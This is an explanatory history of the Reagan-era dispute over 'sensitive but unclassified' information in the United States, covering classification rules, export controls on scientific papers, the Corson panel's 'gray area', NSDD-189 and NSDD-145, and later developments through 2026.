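# The 1980s dispute over "sensitive but unclassified" information in the United States

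## What lay between classified and open information before 1984?

"Sensitive but unclassified" (SBU) is a label that United States agencies have put on information that is not secret enough to classify but that they still want to protect. It has had several official definitions, none of them in statute under that name. Between 1984 and 1987 the Reagan administration tried to protect a very broad class of such information, both the government's own and information derived from it. Scientists, librarians, database companies, banks, civil-liberties groups and members of Congress objected. The White House withdrew the directive that defined the class in March 1987, but the idea survived under other names.

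The episode bears on whether intermediate categories can be stable. These are classes of information that are not classified but whose release or handling the government still restricts. Such a category is stable if, over years, it restricts what its makers meant it to restrict, without spreading to most unclassified information or giving way to classification or openness. By 1984, several partial controls already restricted some unclassified information, and one president before Reagan had tried a general control.

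### Classification under the 1982 order

Presidents set the ordinary rules for classified information by executive order. On 2 April 1982, Reagan signed *National Security Information* (White House, 1982), better known as Executive Order 12356, which replaced a 1978 order. *An Overview of Executive Order 12356* (Schroeder, 1982), a guest article in a Justice Department newsletter, described the changes as a way to strengthen the executive branch's ability to protect such information.

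The order set three levels of classification, according to the damage to national security that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure. They marked information Confidential if they expected damage, Secret if they expected serious damage, and Top Secret if they expected "exceptionally grave damage". The order had no level below Confidential. It defined "national security" as national defense and foreign relations. To be classified, information also had to concern one of ten listed subjects, including weapons, intelligence, cryptology, and scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security.

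Few people could make the original decision to classify information: the president, agency heads and other officials he named in the *Federal Register*, and subordinates to whom those officials gave the power in writing. Reagan's list of May 1982 gave Top Secret authority to two dozen posts. The Secretary of Commerce could classify information only up to Secret, and the secretaries of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services were not on the list. If a grantee, contractor or employee of an agency without the authority thought something needed classifying, they had to send it to an agency that had it, which then had thirty days to decide.

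The order covered only information that the government owned, produced, had others produce for it, or controlled. This included a contractor's missile study for the government, but generally not a chemist's research funded by a private company. The order also barred officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, and from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". If officials were unsure whether to classify something, however, they had to treat it as classified until someone with authority decided. If they were unsure between two levels of classification, they had to use the higher one in the meantime.

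Classification was also burdensome. Anyone who handled the material had to be officially judged trustworthy and have a government purpose for seeing it, and agencies had to control how people stored, sent, copied and destroyed it. These rules were more practical for a war plan than for a document that hundreds of clerks or graduate students used every day.

### What "unclassified" meant

The government had always withheld some information that fell outside the three classification levels. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets people request records from federal agencies and requires the agencies to release them, subject to nine exemptions. Only one exemption depends on classification. The others cover internal personnel rules, material that another statute protects, trade secrets and confidential business information, internal deliberations, personal privacy, certain law-enforcement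 records, reports on banks, and data about oil and gas wells.

So an agency could lawfully refuse to release a company's secret formula or an employee's medical file without anyone having classified either. The act also did not require agencies to publish most records, only to release them on request. Similarly, under the 1982 order, an agency that declassified information after a review had to release it only if no other law allowed the agency to withhold it. Knezo (2003), in *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls*, a history for the Congressional Research Service, adds that agencies have had some discretion over what the exemptions cover, and that several later used those exemptions to define "sensitive" information.

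Agencies had their own stamps for papers that were sensitive but not classified. An undated draft of the White House's *National Security Information* order named three of them, "For Official Use Only", "Limited official use" and "Sensitive", and forbade officials to use them to mark classified material. The stamps were instructions to employees to be careful, and gave the government no control over what outsiders already knew or had worked out for themselves.

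### The partial controls

Some statutes did apply outside the government, and the strictest covered nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a class called Restricted Data, which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is called "born classified" because it is secret from the moment of its creation, without any decision to classify it, even if a private citizen creates it. A 1954 revision let licensed firms with clearances hold some of it for civilian nuclear power.

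Enforcing this against private people proved difficult. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, recounts the best-known attempt. The magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on declassified and publicly available material. The government obtained a preliminary injunction, which the court lifted after a newspaper printed similar information.

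Restricted Data is a second system of classification rather than an intermediate category. In 1981, Congress created an intermediate category alongside it by letting the Secretary of Energy restrict certain unclassified information about nuclear materials and facilities.

Patent law allowed the government to restrict information case by case. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defense agency judged that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents could withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. These restrictions lasted a year at a time, could be renewed, and could apply even to inventions the government had not funded. Many of the orders came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government. Its director, Admiral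 Bobby Inman, told a House subcommittee in 1980 that the NSA had sponsored 260 secrecy orders and had rescinded 62 in a single year.

Export controls were much broader and applied to unclassified information. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department licensed exports of weapons and of technical data directly related to them. Under the Export Administration Act, the Commerce Department did the same for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Technical data was defined broadly. In the Commerce wording that Knezo quoted in 2003, it meant information of any kind "that can be used, or adapted for use" in designing, producing or using an article.

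The term "export" was just as broad. Sharing information with a foreign national inside the United States could count, and so could presenting a paper at an open scientific meeting. In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from a conference of optical engineers, one of the disputes behind the National Academy of Sciences panel that Dale Corson chaired that year.

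A company might need a license to send a blueprint abroad, yet it was less clear that an agency holding the same unclassified blueprint could refuse it to someone who filed a FOIA request. Congress resolved this for the Defense Department in Section 1217 of the Defense Authorization Act for 1984, enacted on 24 September 1983. The section let the Secretary of Defense withhold technical data from the public if the data had a military or space application, the department possessed or controlled them, and they were already subject to export controls. For an intermediate category, this one was fairly clearly defined because it covered only one department's holdings and took its boundary from existing export rules, though any vagueness in those rules carried over.

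The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) had to improvise its controls on information. For years its staff screened everyone who asked to subscribe to its technical bulletins and referred foreigners who wanted export-controlled reports to the State Department for a license. NASA also released some data early to American firms on condition that the firms not publish it or send it abroad for a time. The motive was partly commercial. Some NASA officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they wanted stronger protection against FOIA requests from foreign citizens.

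### President Carter's directive of 1977

Each of these controls applied to a subject or a kind of object, such as bombs, inventions or licensable goods. President Carter's directive on telecommunications, PD/NSC-24, was instead based on what an opponent could do with the information. The National Security Agency's *NACSI No. 6002*, a 1984 instruction to contractors, dates the directive to 16 November 1977.

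Growing concern in the mid-1970s that the Soviet Union was intercepting unclassified communications inside the United States led President Carter to direct agencies to protect unclassified information that passed between them and their contractors if it "would be useful to an adversary". The directive dealt with securing telephone and data links and did not tell agencies to keep anything from the public. Officials were also to identify non-governmental information that an adversary would find useful, warn the companies concerned, and encourage them to protect it.

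Carter split the work between two departments. Defense took classified information and unclassified information related to national security. Commerce took the remaining unclassified government information and dealt with the private sector.

The directive created a duty to protect information before anyone had settled what the key phrase meant. The State Department's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Subcommittee Meeting* record the first meeting on carrying out the directive. The subcommittee noted that the "nature and extent" of information useful to an adversary still "needs to be defined", and it asked Defense and Commerce to define it together and to separate what related to national security from what did not. Commerce also had to devise a method for agencies to assess their own information, including whether protecting it would cost more than losing it.

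At the same meeting, Inman reported that 11 telecommunications carriers and 17 defense contractors had received a classified briefing on the threat. Senior executives had heard it, but their working staff evidently had not. The subcommittee agreed that classification had largely stifled honest discussion with business.

The Commerce Department assigned its share of the job to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which ran seminars on the vulnerability of communications for more than 1,500 federal employees. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the lack of definitions significantly hindered this effort, because department heads had no practical guide to what counted as "sensitive" or as "useful to a foreign adversary". Almost any accurate fact about a country's economy or government might be useful to a hostile country, so the second phrase sets no clear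 limit on what an official might protect.

The lack of a definition was only one reason the program ended. Commerce dropped out in 1982 because of general budget cuts. It had also failed to agree with Defense on a joint national policy for cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. The two departments submitted separate proposals because Defense wanted to keep controls on patents and exports and Commerce wanted to minimize them.

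Meanwhile, the Defense Department's role grew. In April 1982, a national policy called for protecting sensitive information that the government or defense contractors sent by satellite, and in May another policy extended this to all types of transmission systems. Neither policy included a way to pay for the protection. NSA's 1984 instruction addressed this by authorizing agencies and contractors to buy approved equipment.

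### The NSA and the National Bureau of Standards

This division of labor mattered because the two departments relied on very different agencies. President Truman created the NSA in 1952 by a top secret order, and it did much of its work in secret. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), in the Commerce Department, was a civilian agency that published its work. The Brooks Act of 1965 gave the NBS authority to set standards for the computers that federal agencies used, which it used to begin a program in computer and communications security in 1973.

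In 1977 the NBS, with technical help from the NSA, adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a published method for scrambling data that banks and civilian agencies came to rely on. The NSA protects American communications, but it also reads foreign ones, which becomes harder as good encryption spreads. Howard Rosenbloom, an NSA official, explained at the 1977 subcommittee meeting that the agency had used classified methods to test and strengthen the standard, and that the public distrusted the result because the agency could not reveal those methods.

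Before 1984, a civilian agency set the computer-security standards for ordinary government work under statutory authority, while the NSA's formal role centered on classified information and on unclassified communications related to national security. NSDD-145, Reagan's 1984 directive on telecommunications and computer security, disrupted that arrangement.

### Fear of Soviet collection

By the early 1980s the worry had widened from intercepted telephone calls to Soviet acquisition of Western technology in general. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set out the case in a public report in April 1982, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted in *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). The CIA report described a national program, approved by top Soviet leaders, that combined purchases, scientific exchanges, trade fraud and espionage.

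Several of the CIA's points concerned publicly available material. Soviet organizations gathered scientific literature and unclassified documents, some of which had been automatically declassified with age. Soviet visitors attended trade shows and approached small firms that had new technologies, hoping to learn about them before the U.S. government noticed a military use. The CIA argued that such information became significant to weapons designers when it was collected "on a massive scale and centrally processed".

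Exchange programs drew particular suspicion. The CIA reported that in each of the previous two years, more than a third of the 50 proposals under one program for graduate students and young faculty had been completely unacceptable because of the technology at risk. It also cited a Soviet scientist who got himself assigned to work on fuel-air explosives in the United States, and it inferred that he "almost certainly" went home to work on related weapons.

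The report supports controls on open information less strongly than this list suggests. Its most concrete cases did not involve open information. One was the Kama truck plant, built with more than $1.5 billion of Western equipment and technology, whose trucks Soviet forces were using in Afghanistan. Another was William Bell, a radar engineer who sold more than 20 classified reports to a Polish intelligence officer for about $110,000. The CIA wrote that intelligence services had obtained the "overwhelming majority" of the militarily significant technology. Open material could still have mattered, because those services also used open methods and the CIA held that legal and illegal acquisitions were often most valuable in combination. But the CIA did not estimate how much the open material contributed.

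Better evidence reached the public in September 1985, a year after Reagan signed NSDD-145. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) described how Soviet defense ministries listed the technology they wanted, with a budget for each item, and how a powerful state commission passed the lists to the KGB and other collectors. The New York Times (1985) reported that the account was based largely on internal Soviet documents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* credits Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, with exposing the Soviet methods.

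These documents make it hard to argue that the Pentagon invented the collection effort. The Soviet Union was receiving many tens of thousands of documents a year, and thousands of its military research projects benefited. But the document count combined unclassified, classified and proprietary papers, and the benefits were partly the Soviet ministries' own valuations of what they had received. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also judged that most of the acquisitions the Soviets rated most significant had probably already been classified, export-controlled or under some other Western government control. The existing rules had failed to prevent those losses, and a new label for unclassified information would not obviously have done better.

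## How did scientists and the government settle the dispute over unclassified research?

The CIA's concern about open sources soon extended to university science. On 7 January 1982, Admiral Bobby Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, spoke at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). He predicted a "tidal wave" of public outrage and restrictive laws if scientists did not voluntarily let intelligence agencies review their work, according to a Washington Post story that Gilmore (1994) reposted in *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman*. Corson, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences study, later wrote that the speech had started a wide discussion and that the tension Inman described became the study's focus.

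Inman (1982) published his own version, *Classifying Science*, a month later. He proposed that peer review, in which scientists judge one another's plans and papers, should also consider potential harm to the nation, both before the research began and before publication. If reviewers found a restriction necessary, the scientist would have a quick appeal and appropriate compensation. Inman pointed to the voluntary review of cryptography papers as a model, but listed many other fields where publication could do harm, including computer hardware and software, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing procedures.

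Inman made a fair point when he asked why academics objected to publication limits for national security but routinely accepted them from companies protecting trade secrets. But a company's limits bind only the researchers who take its money on those terms, while Inman's proposal would also have covered people without government funding. He rejected the complaint that the government had not made its case. He wrote that the reasons for secrecy were often more sensitive than the information itself, so Congress would have to check them in private. Scientists would therefore have had to accept restrictions without seeing why they were needed.

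William Carey, the executive officer of the AAAS, replied in the same issue of *Aviation Week*. He argued that a scheme without stated limits could cover every discipline, and he expected officials to search proposals for key words and issue secrecy orders on that basis alone. He accepted secrecy for a few "open-and-shut categories" such as weapons-related nuclear research. He thought that if the government wanted to treat cryptology the same way, it should argue for that before Congress.

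### The optical engineering meeting

In late August 1982, the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers held a symposium in San Diego for scientists from 30 countries. Hours before it began, the Commerce Department sent the organizers a telegram warning that presenting "strategic" information might violate export rules. The Defense Department separately pressed authors working under its contracts to withdraw their papers. Many learned of this only when they arrived.

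Counts of the withdrawn papers differ. *Science News* reported about 100, while *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) gave more than 90 of about 500. The following year, Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* put the number at more than 150 of 626. Part of the difference may come from authors who withdrew without a direct order. Defense officials called participants to a hotel room and asked whether the department had sponsored their work and whether they had clearance for their papers. One industrial engineer told the magazine that nobody had asked him to withdraw, but he did so because he feared the penalties for breaking export law.

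The department had some reasons for acting. Four Russians were attending, and a spokesman said most of the papers fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for arms exports. He also blamed contractors for submitting many papers only two or three weeks before the meeting. One withdrawn paper was about small deformable mirrors for a system that would send a laser beam to a satellite and down to submerged submarines. Stephen Bryen, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said the withdrawals had prevented "a significant security disaster".

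The danger in other papers was harder to see. Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, had to drop two papers on atmospheric physics. He said everything in them came from open literature or his own experiment, and his university did not allow secret research. The Defense Department had not classified any of the withdrawn papers. Instead, it used export rules as a category between classified and unclassified, and applied them too late for authors to plan around them. Even George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, called the incident "unfortunate and ill-timed".

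### The Corson panel's "gray area"

The National Academies released the panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), that autumn, with sponsorship from the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, some of it with damaging results, but found that universities and open scientific communication had been the source of "very little" of the problem. It looked closely at losses of technology critical to national security, and nobody showed it a documented example that resulted directly from open communication.

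This finding depended on the evidence officials could produce. The panel assumed that a substantial volume of information had passed through open channels and added to the Soviet scientific base. Still, the agencies that wanted controls had an incentive to show the panel their strongest cases. The panel also said that published science might be of limited military use in the near term because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and Soviet secrecy made it hard for scientists to pass on what they had read.

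The panel worried more about know-how, the practical skill of making something work. A foreign visitor would usually learn this by working in a laboratory for a long time, and could rarely get it from a paper or a short conversation.

The panel divided university research into three classes. By far the largest share should be completely open. Some research clearly needed classification, and the panel suggested considering it when government-supported work would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. Between these lay a small "gray area" where limited restrictions might be appropriate. The panel recommended no restriction of any kind unless the research involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

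1. The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves techniques of process or production.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other friendly nations that could be sources have control systems as secure as the American one.

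For example, a university laboratory working out how to manufacture a denser integrated circuit meets the first criterion because the field moves fast and a process developed on campus can soon reach a factory. It meets the second because chips are dual-use and the work concerns production. The third depends on what information the laboratory could pass on. A paper on the physics of semiconductors would probably not help a weapons builder soon, but the practical steps for making the chip might.

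The fourth criterion could still rule out any restriction. Suppose a Swiss company had the same recipe. Switzerland did not belong to COCOM, the committee through which Western allies coordinated export controls, so the university's work would stay open unless Switzerland's own controls were as secure as the American ones. The National Academies panel thought part of microelectronics belonged in the gray area and called it the most visible example. It saw no way for research on monoclonal antibodies to produce a significant military advance, and it considered aerodynamics too mature a field to give the Soviets a near-term advantage.

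If a project met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel would let the government write two kinds of terms into the research contract. The first could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on the project, though not from classrooms or university buildings. The second could require researchers to send certain manuscripts to the funding agency when they submitted them to a publisher. The agency would then have 60 days to seek changes but could not order them. Officials who still wanted to stop publication would have to classify the work.

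The panel preferred contracts because researchers would know the terms before they started and could negotiate them. Contracts also answer Inman's comparison with companies, since the government would get roughly what a corporate sponsor gets, from researchers who had agreed to it. The panel rejected export rules for gray areas in government-funded university research. Researchers found those rules vague and hard to understand, and universities had no practical way to monitor every seminar or conversation with a foreign visitor. Classification would have driven the work off many campuses, because most universities refused to do classified research.

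The gray area was narrow, and its restrictions were weak. The main restriction applied to people rather than papers, which makes sense if the danger was know-how. The system also relied on cooperation, because an author could ignore the agency's comments and publish. The panel wanted agencies to record and tabulate every restriction so that officials could see how the system was working.

### Three years without a common rule

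At first the gray area had support on both sides. In April 1983, a forum of university presidents and Defense Department officials endorsed a report recommending that the department base its policy on the Corson principles and specify controls in contracts. The report acknowledged a weakness in the arrangement, which would work only if researchers made "an earnest effort" to stop truly sensitive information from spreading.

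The rest of the government could not agree. In December 1982, Reagan ordered a study of which unclassified scientific information the government should control and how. According to Physics Today, the interagency group met as often as three times a week and wrote seven drafts, but never fully agreed on any of them, and disbanded in late February 1983. A second, broader study also covered research the government had not funded. By then, some ten departments and agencies had 44 separate activities under way to study or carry out export controls.

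Meanwhile, officials kept applying the old rules unevenly. Two engineering societies had scheduled a session on military uses of optical fibers for a New Orleans meeting in February 1983. An Army command labeled one of the papers "sensitive" and subject to export control, so its author withdrew it. The other speakers then withdrew theirs, and the session collapsed. In the nearby exhibit hall, Hughes Aircraft displayed an optical-fiber guidance system that could be used in an antitank missile, but the Army command never complained.

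Review before publication was also spreading. In September 1982, Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, had called for all new and renewed contracts and grants for the department's basic research to require an advance copy of any paper, "for comment and not for approval". By 1985, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report*, a Harvard document on federal secrecy rules, such requirements had reached several departments and some research unrelated to national security. Harvard was an interested party, but if its account is right, agencies had adopted one of the panel's remedies without the four criteria meant to limit it, so the gray area was never properly tried as the panel designed it.

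### NSDD-189 and its two-way rule

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on 21 September 1985. A White House (1985) statement six days later presented it as a response to "widespread concern" that controls on sensitive technology could restrain the open exchange of fundamental science. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), cited the Corson panel's finding that universities were a minor source of leaks and included a warning that a bigger problem might develop as government, universities and industry worked together more closely.

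The directive replaced the panel's three classes with two. The products of fundamental research were to "remain unrestricted" to "the maximum extent possible". When national security required control of information from federally funded fundamental research, agencies were to classify it. They had to decide whether to classify a project before funding it, and to review it periodically afterwards. They could not restrict "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified research of this kind "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

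Under the Corson scheme, the chip laboratory's funding agency could have left the project unclassified while barring Soviet-bloc researchers and asking to see manuscripts. Under NSDD-189, if the project was fundamental research, the agency had to classify it or leave it open unless a statute allowed another restriction. To classify it, the agency had to meet the requirements of the 1982 order, and the university would probably have withdrawn. An agency therefore had much less reason to restrict research casually.

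NSDD-189 defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excluded proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. Including applied research mattered because, in San Diego, Defense officials had disputed many authors' claims that their work was basic rather than applied. Under the directive, that distinction alone would not have justified a restriction.

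However, the definition of fundamental research depends on how people usually treat the results, not on how dangerous they are. This makes it somewhat circular. If a university accepts a contract that limits publication, an agency can argue that the results are not the kind people ordinarily publish, and that the project was therefore never fundamental research. The protection is thus weakest for universities willing to accept restrictions.

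The Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data* reported that the directive's language also seemed designed to clear up the use of the stamp "sensitive" to keep foreign nationals away from certain research. The classification rules did not authorize that stamp.

### The exception for statutes

The final clause of the directive left export controls in place. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, pointed out in his covering memorandum to agencies that the directive "preserves the ability of the agencies to control unclassified information" where Congress had expressly authorized them to do so. In a November 1985 editorial, Physics Today gave the laws behind ITAR and the Export Administration Act as examples and said this "out" needed watching. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called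 it a loophole.

NSDD-189's exception for restrictions set by statute was a large one. The Defense Department had justified most of the San Diego withdrawals under ITAR, which rested on a statute. If officials judged that a similar paper contained arms-related technical data, NSDD-189 did not clearly prevent them from demanding a license again. The directive dropped the Corson panel's gray area but did not adopt the panel's limit on export rules.

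The effect of the exception then depended on the export rules. By 2003, according to Knezo, both the State and Commerce regulations excluded fundamental research, and ITAR did not treat information presented at open scientific meetings as controlled technical data. These rules closed much of the gap left by the exception, but they could change without any change to NSDD-189.

In 1999, part of space science again fell into a category between classified and open, when information about satellites and spacecraft instruments came under the State Department's jurisdiction and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Researchers complained that the rules now covered work that the fundamental research exclusion had once protected, and that this curtailed their conference talks, campus research and foreign collaborations. In March 2002, the State Department exempted universities from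 licensing for some exchanges with institutions in allied countries, provided that collaborators there guaranteed that researchers from other countries would not receive restricted information. Knezo reported that some university researchers still found the rules unclear.

### Did the settlement work?

NSDD-189 arguably worked because its rule was simple. A scientist with an unclassified fundamental project could generally expect to publish, and an agency official could not create a new label to prevent it. Because the rule recognized only classified and unclassified research, it also avoided the question of which unclassified research was sensitive enough to control, on which the interagency group had failed to agree. The policy has lasted more than forty years, whereas the White House withdrew the Poindexter directive on sensitive information within five months. It is hard to measure how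 many restrictions NSDD-189 prevented, partly because it did not include the panel's recommendation that agencies keep count of restrictions.

There is also a good case that NSDD-189 postponed the problem. It protected federally funded fundamental research but did not cover industrial development, commercial databases or most of the government's own records, which were the subject of the wider dispute over unclassified information. Reagan had signed NSDD-145 a year before NSDD-189, and scientists were among those who objected when the Poindexter directive followed in 1986. In January 1987, Physics Today's *Making waves* described NSDD-189 as "an uneasy truce".

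Both views are partly right, but by different standards. The directive gave one kind of research fairly durable protection by not creating an intermediate category for it. But it did not settle how to handle research that was too sensitive to share freely but not dangerous enough to classify. The Corson panel thought such research was rare, and if so, leaving it open did only modest harm. If it became common, as the directive suggested it might, officials would have more reason to turn to statutes or to treat projects as something other than fundamental research.

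### NSDD-189 since 2001

The attacks of September 2001 renewed concern that published research could help people build weapons of mass destruction, but the Congressional Research Service (2006) still described NSDD-189 as current federal policy. Agencies did not always follow it. On 26 June 2008, John Young, the under secretary of defense responsible for acquisition and technology, directed the military services and defense agencies to keep fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, he was responding to concerns that restrictions on unclassified research funded by the Defense Department had increased since the attacks.

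A later under secretary, Ashton Carter, issued a nearly identical memorandum, though the Federation of American Scientists found no evident reason why the department needed it. Carter called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" when national security required control, but his exception covered regulations as well as statutes, which made it broader because agencies write regulations themselves. These reaffirmations show that senior officials still accepted the principle. The 2008 reaffirmation also suggests that agencies had moved away from it, and that a presidential directive alone does not ensure compliance.

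In 2025, COGR, an association of research universities, reported that the Defense Department had again reaffirmed its commitment to NSDD-189. According to the Association of American Universities, Congress used the defense authorization act for 2025 to bar the department from funding universities that conduct fundamental research with certain listed foreign entities, and extended the funding limits in the act for 2026. These restrictions are compatible with NSDD-189 because they come from statutes.

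The new funding limits resemble the Corson panel's first contract term, which would have kept some foreign nationals out of certain projects. But the panel's restriction applied only when a technology met all four criteria. The new limits depend on who the partner is, so they can affect research that the panel would have left completely open. A university can lose defense money because of a collaborator even if it remains free to publish its results.

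Executive agencies are also paying more attention to the people and institutions behind research. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense* describes new directives that set up continuous vetting, automated monitoring and standard reporting of foreign support at the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) wrote in March that concern about China and illicit technology transfer had put the premise of NSDD-189, that open university research is a strategic advantage, "under pressure" and could lead to tighter export controls.

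In August 2026, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* made protection from "foreign theft, diversion, and exploitation" one of its four aims, while calling for safeguards that respect Americans' liberties and do not unduly slow innovation. Entities that the government considers high-risk would lose access to fundamental research under the strategy, ExecutiveGov reported. The administration also wants to attract and keep leading foreign researchers in critical fields (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). To do both, agencies will have to decide which foreign researchers and institutions are too risky, but the two-way rule of 1985 gives them no criteria for deciding.

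## What did the 1984 and 1986 directives order?

Two other documents covered unclassified information much more broadly than NSDD-189. NSDD-145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984, created a class of sensitive but unclassified information but did not define it. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, defined it on 29 October 1986 in a short policy, NTISSP No. 2, better known as the Poindexter directive.

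### Three kinds of information

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (NSDD-145, 1984) opened by stating that computers and communications networks were merging. It said that foreign governments were already using widely available equipment to intercept messages and get into systems, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. It added that unclassified items could reveal secrets when put together.

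The directive then set a different rule for each of three kinds of information. Agencies had to secure any system that handled classified information "by such means as are necessary to prevent compromise or exploitation". They also had to protect systems that handled other sensitive "government or government-derived information" if its loss "could adversely affect the national security interest", but only in proportion to the threat and the possible damage. For privately owned sensitive information, officials could only "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" the owners.

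A war plan on an Army computer, for example, needed whatever security would keep it safe. An unclassified schedule of fuel deliveries to air bases might need some protection, because a spy could use it to guess when aircraft would move. An oil company's geological surveys might interest a hostile government, but the company could ignore any advice about protecting them.

The government had no power to command private owners, but it directed a cabinet-level group to identify categories of sensitive private information and recommend ways to protect them. A committee below that group was to identify the systems that held such information. Officials who later visited commercial database firms could therefore cite a presidential instruction.

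The phrase "government-derived" made the boundary between compulsory and voluntary protection unclear. For example, a company might buy summaries of government reports and charge subscribers to search them. The information would come from the government, but the computer and the business would be private. NSDD-145 defined "telecommunications" and three other technical terms, but not "sensitive", "government-derived" or "national security interest".

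### The steering group, the committee and the NSA

The national security adviser chaired the cabinet-level body, the Systems Security Steering Group. Its other members were the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Defense, the attorney general, the budget director and the director of central intelligence. The group oversaw the whole effort and reviewed agencies' security spending plans.

The National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NTISSC) set operating policies. An assistant secretary of defense chaired it, and 10 of its 22 members came from the Defense Department, including one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Commerce, Transportation and Energy had one seat each, while Agriculture and Health and Human Services had none, although the committee could admit observers. The NSA supplied the committee's office space and most of its permanent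 staff. A successor committee still issues binding directives for national security systems, under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

The secretary of defense became the government's "executive agent", responsible for carrying out the committee's policies, approving minimum security standards and supplying equipment. The director of the NSA did this work for him as "national manager" and could "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments" for the security of telecommunications and computers. The sentence granting this power made no exception for civilian agencies or unclassified information.

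The National Bureau of Standards could still issue computer-security standards, but only with the Steering Group's approval. This restriction was hard to reconcile with the bureau's authority under the Brooks Act. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the bureau had only about 10 professionals working on computer-related security standards, while the NSA's computer security center alone employed about 300 people.

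The NSA used its new position in 1986, when it announced that from 1988 it would stop certifying products based on the published Data Encryption Standard for government use. It would supply its own secret designs instead. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, some companies worried that this might let the NSA eavesdrop on corporate communications.

Under NSDD-145, the national manager could not examine another agency's facilities without the approval of that agency's head, or monitor official communications without telling the agencies concerned. The directive also did not change existing law on the privacy of computer records.

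### Earlier drafts of NSDD-145

NSDD-145 covered only information that bore on national security, a limit that earlier drafts lacked. In August 1983 Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff assembled a small group from several agencies to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive, and the NSA prepared the first draft. A CIA official wrote on a routing sheet that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial.

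The version this group was considering in September, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), covered government-derived information if its loss could harm "the national interest or the rights of U.S. persons". An undated later draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, used nearly the same test. Either would have made the Defense Department responsible for protecting Americans' private records in government computers.

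Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the intelligence agencies. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* questioned whether the secretary of defense and the NSA director were suited to represent the whole government's interest in privacy. It recommended that the attorney general examine whether a military agency could properly pursue that goal. It also pointed out that the rapid spread of word processors meant the proposal would in effect make the secretary of defense responsible for all government information processing. The CIA was also protecting its own role, since it expected to lose several security functions to the NSA.

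The Defense Department was also divided. According to a CIA memorandum of April 1984, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency urged the secretary of defense not to accept a draft labeled final. The CIA official who wrote the memorandum objected to saying that the policy would "initially" focus on telecommunications, because nobody could tell what it would cover later, but the signed directive kept the word.

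Reagan's final text met several of the objections. It replaced "the national interest or the rights of US persons" with "the national security interest". It also added the attorney general to the Steering Group and gave the group, instead of the NSA director, the power to approve the Bureau of Standards' computer-security standards. These changes suggest officials understood how much the wider test would have covered and chose the narrower one.

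### The General Accounting Office's criticism

Even the narrower test was undefined, as Reed (1985) pointed out in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145* at a House subcommittee hearing in June 1985. Warren Reed, a director at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still called the directive a move in the right direction. A year earlier, the subcommittee had complained that nobody was leading the government's work on computer security.

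Reed worried that the Steering Group could define the new category broadly and so change how civilian agencies and businesses handled their information. He said it might include the Transportation Department's information on hazardous materials, the Federal Aviation Administration's on flight safety, and the Federal Reserve's on monetary policy. A saboteur could use the information on hazardous materials, and a foreign government might profit from early knowledge of monetary policy. But secrecy can also do harm, because fire crews need to know which chemicals are on a train and pilots need to know about faults in an aircraft.

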